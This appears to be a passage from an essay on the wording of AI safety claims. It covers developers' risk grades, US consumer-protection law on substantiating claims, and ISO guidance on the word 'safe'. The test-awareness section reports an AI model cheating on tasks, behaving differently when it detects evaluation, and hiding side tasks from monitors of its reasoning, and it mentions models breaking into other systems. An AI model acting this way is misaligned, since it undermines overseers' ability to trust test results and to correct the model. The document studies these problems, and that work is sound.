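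By November the wording had become more specific. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has “strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse”, and that these allow the company to offer the model to everyone. “Strong” is as vague as “safe”, but readers can see what the safeguards cover and what they are for.

### When the model recognises the test

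The 3/n bound applies to ordinary use only if the tests resemble ordinary use. For most products, this requires realistic test conditions, but an AI model can also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI has acknowledged that such awareness has affected the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes.

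In a November 2026 experiment, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when one line was added to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark. A test that always included that line would have underestimated the rate without it by a factor of almost five. If the same factor applied to a test with no failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use would rise from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

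There is no good reason to apply that factor to other behaviours, such as deception or sabotage, since it was measured only for cheating. It is also unclear why the line worked. The model may have behaved better because it thought someone was grading it, or because it took the word “benchmark” as a reminder that shortcuts would defeat the purpose of the task. In the second case, the line worked more like an instruction, and developers could reduce cheating in ordinary use by stating the rules more clearly. In either case, the 7% describes only the model's behaviour with the added line.

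A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse, as probably happened in the July incidents, so a developer cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that every result is too favourable. The developer has to compare the model's behaviour with and without the cues, as the November experiment did, and report the conditions with the score.

Developers can look for signs of awareness in the model's written reasoning, but this may become harder. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling their written reasoning and completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic considered this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A clean test result is weaker evidence for such a model than for one whose reasoning reveals more.

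### How “very low” became “low”

Anthropic's risk grades cover a narrower danger than misbehaviour in general. The Opus 5 card describes this danger as a widely trusted model, with access to sensitive assets and some ability to hide what it does, taking actions that “irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe”. A grade of “very low” can therefore be correct even if the model does a good deal of ordinary harm, such as breaking into a company's database.

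Anthropic uses “low” on two scales that are easy to confuse. In June it called Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour “low” and assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as “very low”. The first grade describes how the model behaved in an audit, while the second describes the chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe.

Anthropic explained the phrase “very low but not negligible” in a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. As quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it meant that the models posed no “significant risk” of autonomous actions that “contribute significantly” to later catastrophic outcomes. This explanation specifies the kind of event but still relies on a word of degree, “significant”, which one reader might apply to a chance of one in a thousand and another only to chances of at least one in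 twenty. Intelligence agencies have tried to solve this problem by assigning such words ranges of probability.

Anthropic used the same phrase in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, it graded the risk from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, as “very low, but higher than for previous models”.

| Date | Models | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
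| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| 14 August 2026 | Models in the August Risk Report | Low |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The April grade is the most informative in the table because its added clause shows that the risk rose even though the main term stayed the same. Without that clause, a developer can keep writing “very low” while letting risk increase over several models in a row.

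In the September card, Anthropic attributed the change to “increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures”. It did not claim to have measured a rise in danger. Raising a risk grade only because of uncertainty can be reasonable. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessor was confident that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, but now thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 2%. The overall estimate rises to 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%, nearly five times the old one, although 0.1% still seems the most likely value. The incidents gave Anthropic good grounds for such a revision, since they showed that its tests and records could miss serious behaviour for months.

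Anthropic withdrew a reassuring word when contrary evidence appeared, and explained why. But a reader who sees only “low” cannot tell a known small risk from a poorly understood one. The difference matters because more safeguards would help with the first, and better tests with the second.

The August report argues for its grade at length, in a form much like a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). Among other things, it claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about is “very unlikely”. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and the alignment assessment. Two of these claims are that such misalignment is “unlikely”, and two that it is “somewhat unlikely”. Several moderate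 pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share the same error. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, the alignment assessment would be weaker evidence, and perhaps so would the experience with earlier models.

Another claim is that, if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is “somewhat likely to be mitigated”. Two readers can accept every claim in this argument and still reach very different estimates of the remaining risk. A reader who takes “very unlikely” as 1% and “somewhat likely” as 70% gets 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. A reader who takes them as 10% and 55% gets 10% × 45%, or 4.5%, which is fifteen times as high and hardly low for a catastrophe.

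### What survives in headlines

News reports said that a grade had changed but left out much of what the change meant. The headline of OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, gives neither the old grade nor the new one. A reader could easily think the risk was now high. The headline also suggests that the danger itself had grown, although Anthropic had cited uncertainty.

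SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) gives both grades but describes the risk as one of “smaller hazards”, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems. Anthropic had graded the risk of catastrophic harm. Someone who read only this article would think Anthropic had made the much stronger claim that the risk of tampering was low, even though its models had broken into other organisations' systems several times that year.

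The change of grade was easy to put in a headline, and it drew attention away from other parts of the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* observed that most coverage led on misalignment, and argued that the most serious disclosure concerned biological weapons. Filters meant to stop models from helping to build such weapons had been off in contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and raised its past assessment of this risk. Anthropic had assumed in its earlier grade that the filters were running, much as it had assumed that its test environments were offline.

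### Words that grade capability

OpenAI's best-known risk words, “High” and “Critical”, instead describe a model's capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, capability is High if the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means roughly thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical. Google similarly defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if no countermeasures are taken.

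A model can therefore be “High” in OpenAI's terms and “low” in Anthropic's without contradiction. OpenAI's word describes what the model could do, and Anthropic's describes the risk that remains after safeguards. A buyer who compares the two companies by these words would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's model is more dangerous.

Anthropic also uses capability categories. A model has “CB-1” capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons, with potential for catastrophic damage. It has “CB-2” capabilities if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as a CB-1 model, applies the corresponding protections, and calls the remaining risk “low but still not negligible”. Publishing both the capability category and the remaining risk is clearer than publishing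 either alone, because readers can see how much the low risk rating depends on the protections working.

Attaching duties to a word makes it harder to use carelessly. A developer who writes “High” has to provide the safeguards, and an outsider can ask to see them, whereas writing “very low” creates no obligations. But the duties also give developers a reason to avoid the word. Anthropic's practice partly solves this problem. It admits that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has CB-1 capabilities, and “conservatively” treats its models as though they do. Anthropic explains that once the safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it may discuss the question in less detail. The label then shows readers which protections apply, but is a less precise guide to what the model can do.

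### Reviewers' objections

Outside reviewers have objected more to the support for Anthropic's grades than to the grades themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this, citing problems with the argument's rigour. A reviewer can hold this view and still think the risk is small. By August the grade was "low", a word that does not show how confident Anthropic was in it. The commentary for security specialists found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident than before, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

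METR reviewed the misalignment grade again in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the August report. Reviewers who rely only on that report can test whether “low” follows from the evidence Anthropic presents, but not whether that evidence is accurate or complete. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

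Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews most major system cards, objects more broadly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody outside Anthropic can tell in advance what result would change the grade. Mowshowitz calls the grading “a function of vibes”, saying that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides by feel whether a new model has crossed a line. For biology, Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to state what higher number would have triggered the next threshold. Mowshowitz still thinks that most of the resulting decisions are good and tentatively agrees with “low” for misalignment. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the same writer, praised the company for disclosing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

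Anthropic has reasons for relying on judgement. It wrote in the Fable 5.1 card that how it assesses risk must evolve as new evidence emerges, and it warned in the Opus 5 card that short automated tests may not capture how much a model helps with real research. A precise, fixed pass mark on such a test could still measure the wrong thing. Tests also quickly become too easy for new models, so a pass mark set in February may be useless by August.

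Numerical thresholds also require judgement. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. One of its two reasons was that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the threshold did not apply to Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz disagreed. The estimate was too uncertain and too close to the threshold for a numerical rule to settle the matter, but the rule did let an outsider see what the disagreement was about.

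## US law on evidence for AI safety claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, can demand the evidence for a developer's safety claim, while outsiders who doubt the claim can usually only criticise it. For decades the FTC has required sellers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. Lawyers call this requirement substantiation. It closely resembles a rule that developers may write "secure" only with specific evidence.

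### How the FTC tests a claim

In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that it judges a claim by how a reasonable consumer would understand the whole advertisement. If a claim has several reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Outlandish readings don't count, so a bakery may sell “Danish pastry” made in America.

The FTC also considers an advertisement's audience, so it judges one aimed at doctors by what doctors know. "Isolated" might therefore be acceptable in a paper for security engineers, who would ask which connections remain open, but deceptive in a brochure for schools. A misleading headline may be deceptive even if accurate details appear further down, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

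The FTC then asks whether the claim is objective. It generally ignores boasts that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and opinions whose source and limits they understand. Context can turn a boast into a claim, as when the FTC refused to excuse a seller who called a television antenna an “electronic miracle”. “Aligned” could be an objective claim or a boast. “Our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit” is objective, since it names a test and a ranking, while “built to be aligned with humanity” is closer to a boast. Even if a risk grade such as “very low” is an opinion, the FTC can act against it if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it or buyers reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

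To be deceptive, a claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what buyers do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material, so a developer could rarely defend “secure” by arguing that the word didn't matter to buyers.

Finally, the seller needs a reasonable basis for the claim. Under an FTC policy statement (1984), a seller who writes “tests prove” must have such tests. Where the words imply no particular level of proof, the FTC considers the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts think reasonable. For “no internet access”, these factors clearly support checking, because an engineer can easily test the connections and a false claim can cause serious harm. They give much less guidance on “aligned”, since experts disagree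 about what evidence would be adequate.

A seller must have evidence for a claim before making it. A seller who guesses and turns out to be right has still broken the law, although the FTC may decide not to prosecute.

But the seller does not have to publish the evidence. In 1984 the FTC planned to request it privately from individual companies, and expected to keep most investigations confidential until they were complete. It had stopped sending the same demands to whole industries, which had cost a lot and achieved little. A reader who sees “secure” on a product page cannot check the claim, so the rule makes the word more informative only if sellers expect the FTC to request the evidence.

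### Four settled cases

The FTC has applied the rule to several claims about security and AI. All four companies below settled, so no judge decided whether their words were deceptive.

From at least June 2016 the videoconferencing company Zoom advertised “end-to-end” encryption, in which only the participants hold the keys to decode a meeting. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Zoom, the company's own servers held the keys to all meetings except those that customers hosted on their own machines. Zoom apologised in April 2020, saying that it had not followed the “commonly accepted definition” of the term and had never meant to deceive anyone. This excuse was weak because a Zoom white paper from January 2019 had explained the term in the ordinary way.

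Zoom also advertised 256-bit keys but used 128-bit ones. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many for an attacker to try, so users probably had more reason to care about who held the keys than about key length.

Zoom also made vaguer statements, such as that it took “security seriously”. The FTC quoted these, but its charges, as it summarised them for businesses, concerned specific claims about encryption and storage, as well as a software update that bypassed a browser safeguard.

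The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Zoom from misrepresenting its security features “in any manner, expressly or by implication”. Zoom must also run a security programme and have outsiders assess it every two years for twenty years. The assessors must list the evidence they examined and may not rely mainly on the word of Zoom's managers. No such protection existed for readers of OpenAI's statement that it had “tested and validated” its sandbox.

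Evolv sells scanners that look for weapons on people entering schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a school's scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which an attacker then used to stab a student. Staff raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If half of harmless visitors set off the alarm, the alarm's likelihood ratio is at most 2, even if the scanner never misses a weapon. An alarm would then raise the chance that someone is carrying a weapon from one in 1,000 to only about one in 500.

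Evolv insisted that its scanners were for “weapons detection” and were not metal detectors. The FTC called this “solely a marketing distinction”, in a passage quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, because the scanners detected only metal. A claim that a test was independent also needs evidence. Evolv promoted a test by a “fully independent third party”, but *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) recounts the FTC's allegation that Evolv had helped to design the test and to remove unfavourable findings from the report.

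The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Evolv comes closer than the Zoom order to requiring evidence for the words a company uses. Evolv may make claims about its scanners' accuracy, testing or use of AI only if it has “Competent and Reliable Evidence” for them “at the time such representation is made”. This means tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The restriction also covers claims made by implication or through a product name or illustration. Evolv therefore cannot lawfully replace an unsupported sentence with a picture that suggests the same thing, as it could under a list of banned words.

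Some schools could also cancel their contracts. The FTC excluded schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, presumably because they had already seen how well the scanners worked.

IntelliVision advertised facial recognition software with “zero gender or racial bias” that “cannot be fooled by a photo or video image”. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision, the company had no tests of the bias claim, and NIST's tests showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. The company had tested its defence against photos, but not enough to support such an absolute claim. The FTC charged that both claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so it did not have to show that anyone could fool the system. By the 3/n rule, no finite number of trials could fully support “cannot”.

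A second *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) says that people could define “bias” by error rates, by the developers' intentions or by the care they took, and it declines to choose. But IntelliVision had not specified a meaning either, so in Ferguson's view it had to substantiate every reasonable reading. Sellers therefore have a good reason to define their words. A developer who advertises a “secure, isolated environment” might have to support most of the meanings a reader could find in that phrase. One who reports only that two testers failed to get out in forty hours has far fewer to defend. Ferguson was speaking only for himself, but he relied on the FTC's 1983 and 1984 policies and now chairs the agency.

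The order against IntelliVision became final in January 2025. According to *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the order lasts twenty years and requires evidence for the company's claims about its technology.

Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, and that it was right just 53% of the time on general text. If the detector errs equally often on human and AI text, an “AI” verdict has a likelihood ratio of 98/2, or 49, at the advertised accuracy. At the tested accuracy the ratio is 53/47, or about 1.1, so the verdict is almost worthless. The advertisement did not say what kind of writing the 98% applied to, and a buyer checking a blog post could not have known that the kind of writing mattered. The FTC ordered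 Workado to stop making unsubstantiated claims, according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026).

An unsupported claim may cost a company little the first time. Ferguson explains that since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC cannot obtain money for past violations under the provision it used against Evolv, although another provision lets it seek redress for consumers. Violating an FTC order is riskier because it can bring civil penalties, which the FTC put at up to $43,280 per violation when it settled with Zoom.

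### The investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026). *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that officials say the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. If so, the disclosure did not prompt the investigation, though it gave the FTC much more to ask about.

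On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and let it gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Each runs to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. With these it could compare what a company told customers on a given date with what its engineers knew.

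Curi also reported that the FTC planned to compel executives to testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. Brinsa writes that the FTC intended to ask METR, which investigated the July breaches, for information, among others. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined further comment. The FTC did not accuse either company of breaking the law when it confirmed the investigation.

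The settled cases are an imperfect guide to what might follow, because Zoom's and Evolv's customers bought the products that the disputed words described, whereas nobody bought OpenAI's test environment and the breaches harmed outsiders. To bring a deception case over “isolated”, the FTC would probably have to find the word, or something like it, in a place where it could influence a customer. Brinsa suggests that one such place could be a sales presentation promising a business that agents run in contained environments. Anthropic's prompts included a false statement that Claude had no internet access, but this was not advertising.

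State governments can also challenge safety claims. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must not make “a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk” from those models, or about how they manage that risk, even if no customer is involved. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not make such a statement about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

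Neither prohibition applies to a statement “made in good faith” that “was reasonable under the circumstances”. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers.

The rule defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The rule does not cover models trained with computing power below its threshold, even capable ones.

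The law was written for statements like Anthropic's grade of “very low” risk, though it applies only if the model is large enough. The attorney general would find it hard to prove such a grade false, because nobody can observe a small chance of catastrophe. It would be easier to show that a developer misled people by leaving out evidence it had. The FTC, by contrast, can win by showing that the seller lacked evidence for a claim, whether or not the claim was true.

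The good-faith exception partly closes this gap, because it requires the developer to have been reasonable as well as honest. Suppose a developer sincerely writes that its bioweapon filters limit the risk, but never checked that they were running. The statement is in good faith, but whether it was reasonable depends on whether a careful developer would have checked. If a court decided that a careful developer would have, it would be requiring some evidence, though only for statements that the attorney general had already shown to be materially false or misleading.

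### What the two laws miss

| Statement | FTC's rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| “Agents run in an isolated environment”, on a product page | Needs evidence before publication | Applies only if the statement concerns catastrophic risk or its management |
| “Very low” catastrophic risk, in a system card | Applies if the grade influences customers, though it may count as opinion | Applies if the model used enough computing power |
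| “You have no internet access”, in a test prompt | Not a claim to a consumer | Probably too remote from catastrophic risk |
| “We take safety seriously” | Usually mere praise | Probably too vague to prove false |

Neither law would probably have led anyone to check the false prompt in Anthropic's tests.

The last row suggests a common objection, that liability rewards vagueness. A developer who describes a forty-hour test gives the FTC something to check, while one who says only that it takes safety seriously does not. Zoom did get into trouble for precise claims, but those claims were false. A developer with records of a forty-hour test has little to fear if the FTC asks to see them. The rule puts the most pressure on developers who make specific claims without evidence, since they must either get the evidence or make the claim vaguer. They will probably run the check when it takes little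 work, as with “no internet access”, and choose vaguer wording when it takes a lot, as with “aligned”.

A developer could also say nothing. The FTC can treat an omission as deceptive if it makes the rest of the message misleading, but a seller does not have to disclose everything a buyer would find useful. SB 53 does require large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but those summaries can be vague.

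I would be more concerned about candour after a failure.

Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed its incidents in July, and by October the FTC was demanding documents about safety incidents. A company that expects its disclosures to be used in an investigation may search less thoroughly next time. It is too early to tell whether developers will do this.

### Objections from civil-liberties groups

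In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on “suppression of accuracy” in AI systems. According to Techdirt, the FTC reasons that users expect the most accurate answers available because companies market their models as helpful. On this theory, a developer that steers a model towards other objectives without telling users is likely to be deceiving them. The developer could avoid liability with a clear and prominent disclosure.

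In their *Comments* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that a language model has no neutral, “accurate” state that a developer could return it to, because training a useful model always involves choices about how it should answer. In their view, the First Amendment protects those choices, much as it protects a newspaper's. They also object that a company can normally correct a false claim by no longer making it, whereas the proposal would require it to either rebuild the model to fit the FTC's reading of the claim or carry a disclaimer. They add that the FTC cited no survey or complaints to show what users expect, although it requires companies to have evidence for their own claims.

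The FTC answers the free-speech objection by saying that developers may pursue any objective they disclose. The groups reply that this would force a company to describe its own values as conflicting with accuracy, whereas the government can generally compel only “purely factual and uncontroversial information” in advertising. Techdirt gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes a Catholic worldview and also promises to tell the truth. Disclosing that worldview might not protect Truthly under the proposal.

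The core of the proposal is sound. A company that advertises accurate answers while secretly training its model to give false ones deceives its customers under the 1983 test. The groups accept that the FTC can sue companies that mislead consumers about how an AI product works, and they call its cases against companies such as Evolv and IntelliVision “meaningful consumer protection work”. They object to going from regulating what a company claims about a model to regulating what the model may write.

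That distinction is easy to keep for “isolated”, because an engineer can test a network connection without judging anything the model wrote. It is harder to keep for “aligned”, because the FTC would have to read and judge the model's answers to decide whether it has the values its developer advertises, which is close to what the groups want to prevent. The FTC could avoid much of this by holding developers to a test they had named themselves. The groups suggest something similar. They think benchmarks are still too flawed for the government to require, but could be used as evidence for claims that developers already choose to make.

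## The word “safe” in international standards

The FTC judges a safety word after a company has published it. Since 1990, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have advised the committees that draft standards to use a different word. Their advice appears in Guide 51. The current edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), recommends avoiding “safe” and “safety” as descriptive adjectives “when they convey no useful extra information”. It adds that people are likely to misread these words as an assurance that there is no risk.

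Drafters should instead name the objective wherever possible. A “safety helmet” becomes a “protective helmet”, and a “safe floor-covering” becomes a “slip resistant floor-covering”. This is milder than a ban, because a committee may keep the adjective if it finds it informative.

### What “safe” means in Guide 51

ISO/IEC define safety as “freedom from risk which is not tolerable”. This definition depends on several other terms. For example, a hammer lying near the edge of a scaffold is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. A worker who walks underneath is in a hazardous situation. If the hammer falls and fractures the worker's skull, the fracture is the harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

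Suppose falling tools would seriously injure 10 in every 10,000 workers a year, and helmets and boards along the scaffold's edge cut this to 1. The remaining 1 in 10,000 is the residual risk. Whether the site is safe depends on the tolerable risk, which is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. If they accept 2 in 10,000, the site is safe, but it stops being safe if they later accept only 1 in 20,000, even though the boards and helmets are the same.

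“Safe” combines a measurement with a social judgement. The earliest edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), treated evaluating risk as empirical science and judging safety as a question of what a society finds acceptable. For example, a developer can measure how often a model helps with fraud, but testing cannot determine how much of that help the public should tolerate.

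The 2014 edition also describes “safe” as protected from “recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm”. This description conflicts with the definition when a hazard is unknown. If a scaffold has a hidden crack that makes the risk intolerable, the site is unsafe under the definition but “safe” under the description, because nobody has recognised the crack. A careless company could therefore benefit from not looking for hazards. ISO/IEC limit this problem by asking companies to search for every hazard, from installation to disposal, and to consider how people might foreseeably misuse the product. They also warn that a lack of past accidents does not necessarily mean that the risk is low.

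### How the advice changed

| Edition | Advice on the adjectives | Floor-covering example |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | “Safety” is “not incorrect” but “need not be used” where it stands beside or replaces a word for the function | None |
| 1999 | Avoid “safe” and “safety” “because they convey no useful extra information” | “Non-slip floor-covering” for “safety material” |
| 2014 | Avoid them “when they convey no useful extra information” | “Slip resistant floor-covering” for “safe floor-covering” |

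The 1990 advice was only a note under a definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999) gave it a separate clause and made it much stronger, since advising against the adjectives “because” they add no information implies that they never do. The 2014 edition changed “because” to “when”, which left each committee to decide whether the adjective is informative.

The official floor-covering example also needed correcting. It was meant to show how to avoid overstatement, but for fifteen years it used “non-slip”, which implies that nobody will slip and is as absolute as what readers might take “safe” to mean. “Slip resistant” implies only that slipping is less likely.

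ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition in July 2025. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it.

### “Safe” and “effective” in medicine

Standards for medical devices follow a different rule, set out in ISO/IEC Guide 63, *Guide to the development and inclusion of aspects of safety* (2019). It keeps the noun “safety” but allows “safe” only together with “effective”. A device is safe if its makers have reduced the risks from recognised hazardous situations to an acceptable level, and effective if it fulfils its intended use. Together, the words describe a balance between safety and effectiveness.

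A defibrillator that never delivers a shock cannot shock anyone by mistake, but it is useless to a patient whose heart has stopped. A manufacturer who had to claim “safe and effective” could not rely on the device's low risk alone. The same rule would stop a developer from calling a chatbot “safe” merely because it refuses every question.

### Whether anyone follows the advice

Guide 51 has used “protective helmet” as an example since 1990. The European standard for helmets on building sites and in factories changed its title from “safety” to “protective” helmets in 2025. The committee responsible for the British edition, BSI's *Industrial protective helmets* (2025), is still called “Industrial safety helmets”. The German committee's English name is still “Safety helmets” on the page for the German edition, DIN's *Industrial protective helmets* (2025).

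It isn't clear that Guide 51 caused the change. The standard's foreword lists the main technical changes but doesn't explain the new title. *EN 397:2025/AC:2025 Standard Update*, a summary by the helmet maker KASK, links the new title to “broader hazards and use cases”, such as slips and falls.

Manufacturers still use the old name. JSP's *EN 397:2025 Technical Guidance* acknowledges that “industrial protective helmets” is “now the defined nomenclature”, but also refers to “Safety (aka ‘Protective’) Helmets”. The title of JSP's advice to customers, *Do You Need to Replace Safety Helmets Under EN 397:2025?*, uses only the old name. JSP has a practical reason to keep it, since customers who have always bought safety helmets will probably search for that name. Guide 51 is advice for people who draft standards, so it doesn't restrict what a company writes in its advertising.

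In other standards, “safety” carries useful information. ISO's *Personal protective equipment* (2021) sets requirements for “safety footwear”, and a companion ISO standard from the same year covers “protective footwear”. The toecap of a safety shoe must withstand an impact of 200 joules, while that of a protective shoe must withstand only 100. Replacing “safety” with “protective”, as in the helmet example, would therefore give the stronger shoe the weaker one's name.

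Electrical engineers make a similar distinction. In Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, *safety extra-low voltage system* (2020) defines such a system as one whose voltage stays below a low limit in normal use and after any single fault, including an earth fault (an unintended connection to the ground) in another circuit. *Protective extra-low voltage system* (2020) gives the same definition except that it excludes earth faults in other circuits. Replacing “safety” with “protective” would therefore remove part of the guarantee.

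In these standards “safety” is a grade with a fixed meaning. Specialists know that meaning, but a shopper who has never heard of the two grades of shoe will probably take the word as general reassurance. A later entry, Electropedia's *SELV system* (2021), uses the abbreviation as the term and spells out “safety” only in a note. Engineers keep the distinction, and the term no longer contains a word that could falsely reassure anyone else.

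ISO/IEC Guide 51 does not avoid the adjectives entirely either. It uses “safety signs”, which is harmless because nobody would take it to mean that the signs are free of risk. It also uses “inherently safe design”, which is more questionable. The Guide defines this as measures that eliminate hazards or reduce risks, so a design can qualify while some risk remains.

There is less evidence on whether the advice helps readers. The 2014 edition states that the public often takes “safe” to mean protected from all hazards. This is plausible, but the Guide cites no study to support it, and its bibliography lists only standards and other guides. It also offers no evidence that buyers understand “protective helmet” better than “safety helmet”.

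### What naming the function achieves

A buyer who reads “slip resistant” knows which hazard the manufacturer had in mind. “Safe floor-covering” might reassure a buyer who is worried about fire, but “slip resistant” would not. An engineer can also work out what to test from “slip resistant”, but would have to decide what “safe” means before testing for it.

Naming a product's function is not evidence that the product performs it. "Protective" describes what a helmet is for, and a manufacturer could use the word for one that cracks at the first blow. If manufacturers rename all their safety helmets "protective helmets", good and bad alike, buyers may get a more accurate idea of what the manufacturers are promising, but the new name is no better than the old one for telling which helmets work.

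Guide 51 also advises drafters to state requirements as verifiable performance. Its example is a requirement that a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h must stop within a given number of metres. A standard written this way should list the risks to control, the performance required of each measure and how to check it.

The new helmet standard shows how much these details add. According to KASK, it tests a Type 1 helmet with a 49-joule blow to the crown, roughly the energy of a 5 kg object dropped from one metre. A Type 2 helmet must withstand 98 joules on the crown and 24 joules elsewhere. Both are “protective helmets”, but only Type 2 is tested for blows to the side of the head. Neither is tested for angled blows that twist the head, because no method was available when the committee wrote the standard. BSI states this limitation in the introduction and warns that a helmet “cannot always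 prevent death or long term disability”.

Some of the tests apply only if the manufacturer makes a particular claim. For example, a company that advertises a helmet as electrically insulating must meet the standard's requirements for insulation. This resembles the FTC's rule on substantiation, but here the committee specifies the evidence in advance, so nobody has to argue later about what counts as adequate.

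### Applying the method to “safe model”

Replacing “safe” with a more specific term works for helmets because protection is their main purpose. A floor covering has other purposes, but “slip resistant” still works because slipping is an obvious hazard. A general-purpose AI model has no single main function, and nobody has a complete list of its hazards.

A developer could replace “safe model” with “model that refuses to help make biological weapons”, “model that stays within its test environment” or “model that does not encourage self-harm”. Each phrase is more informative than “safe model”, but none covers everything a reader might have understood by “safe”. Even a long list of such phrases would omit hazards that nobody has recognised yet.

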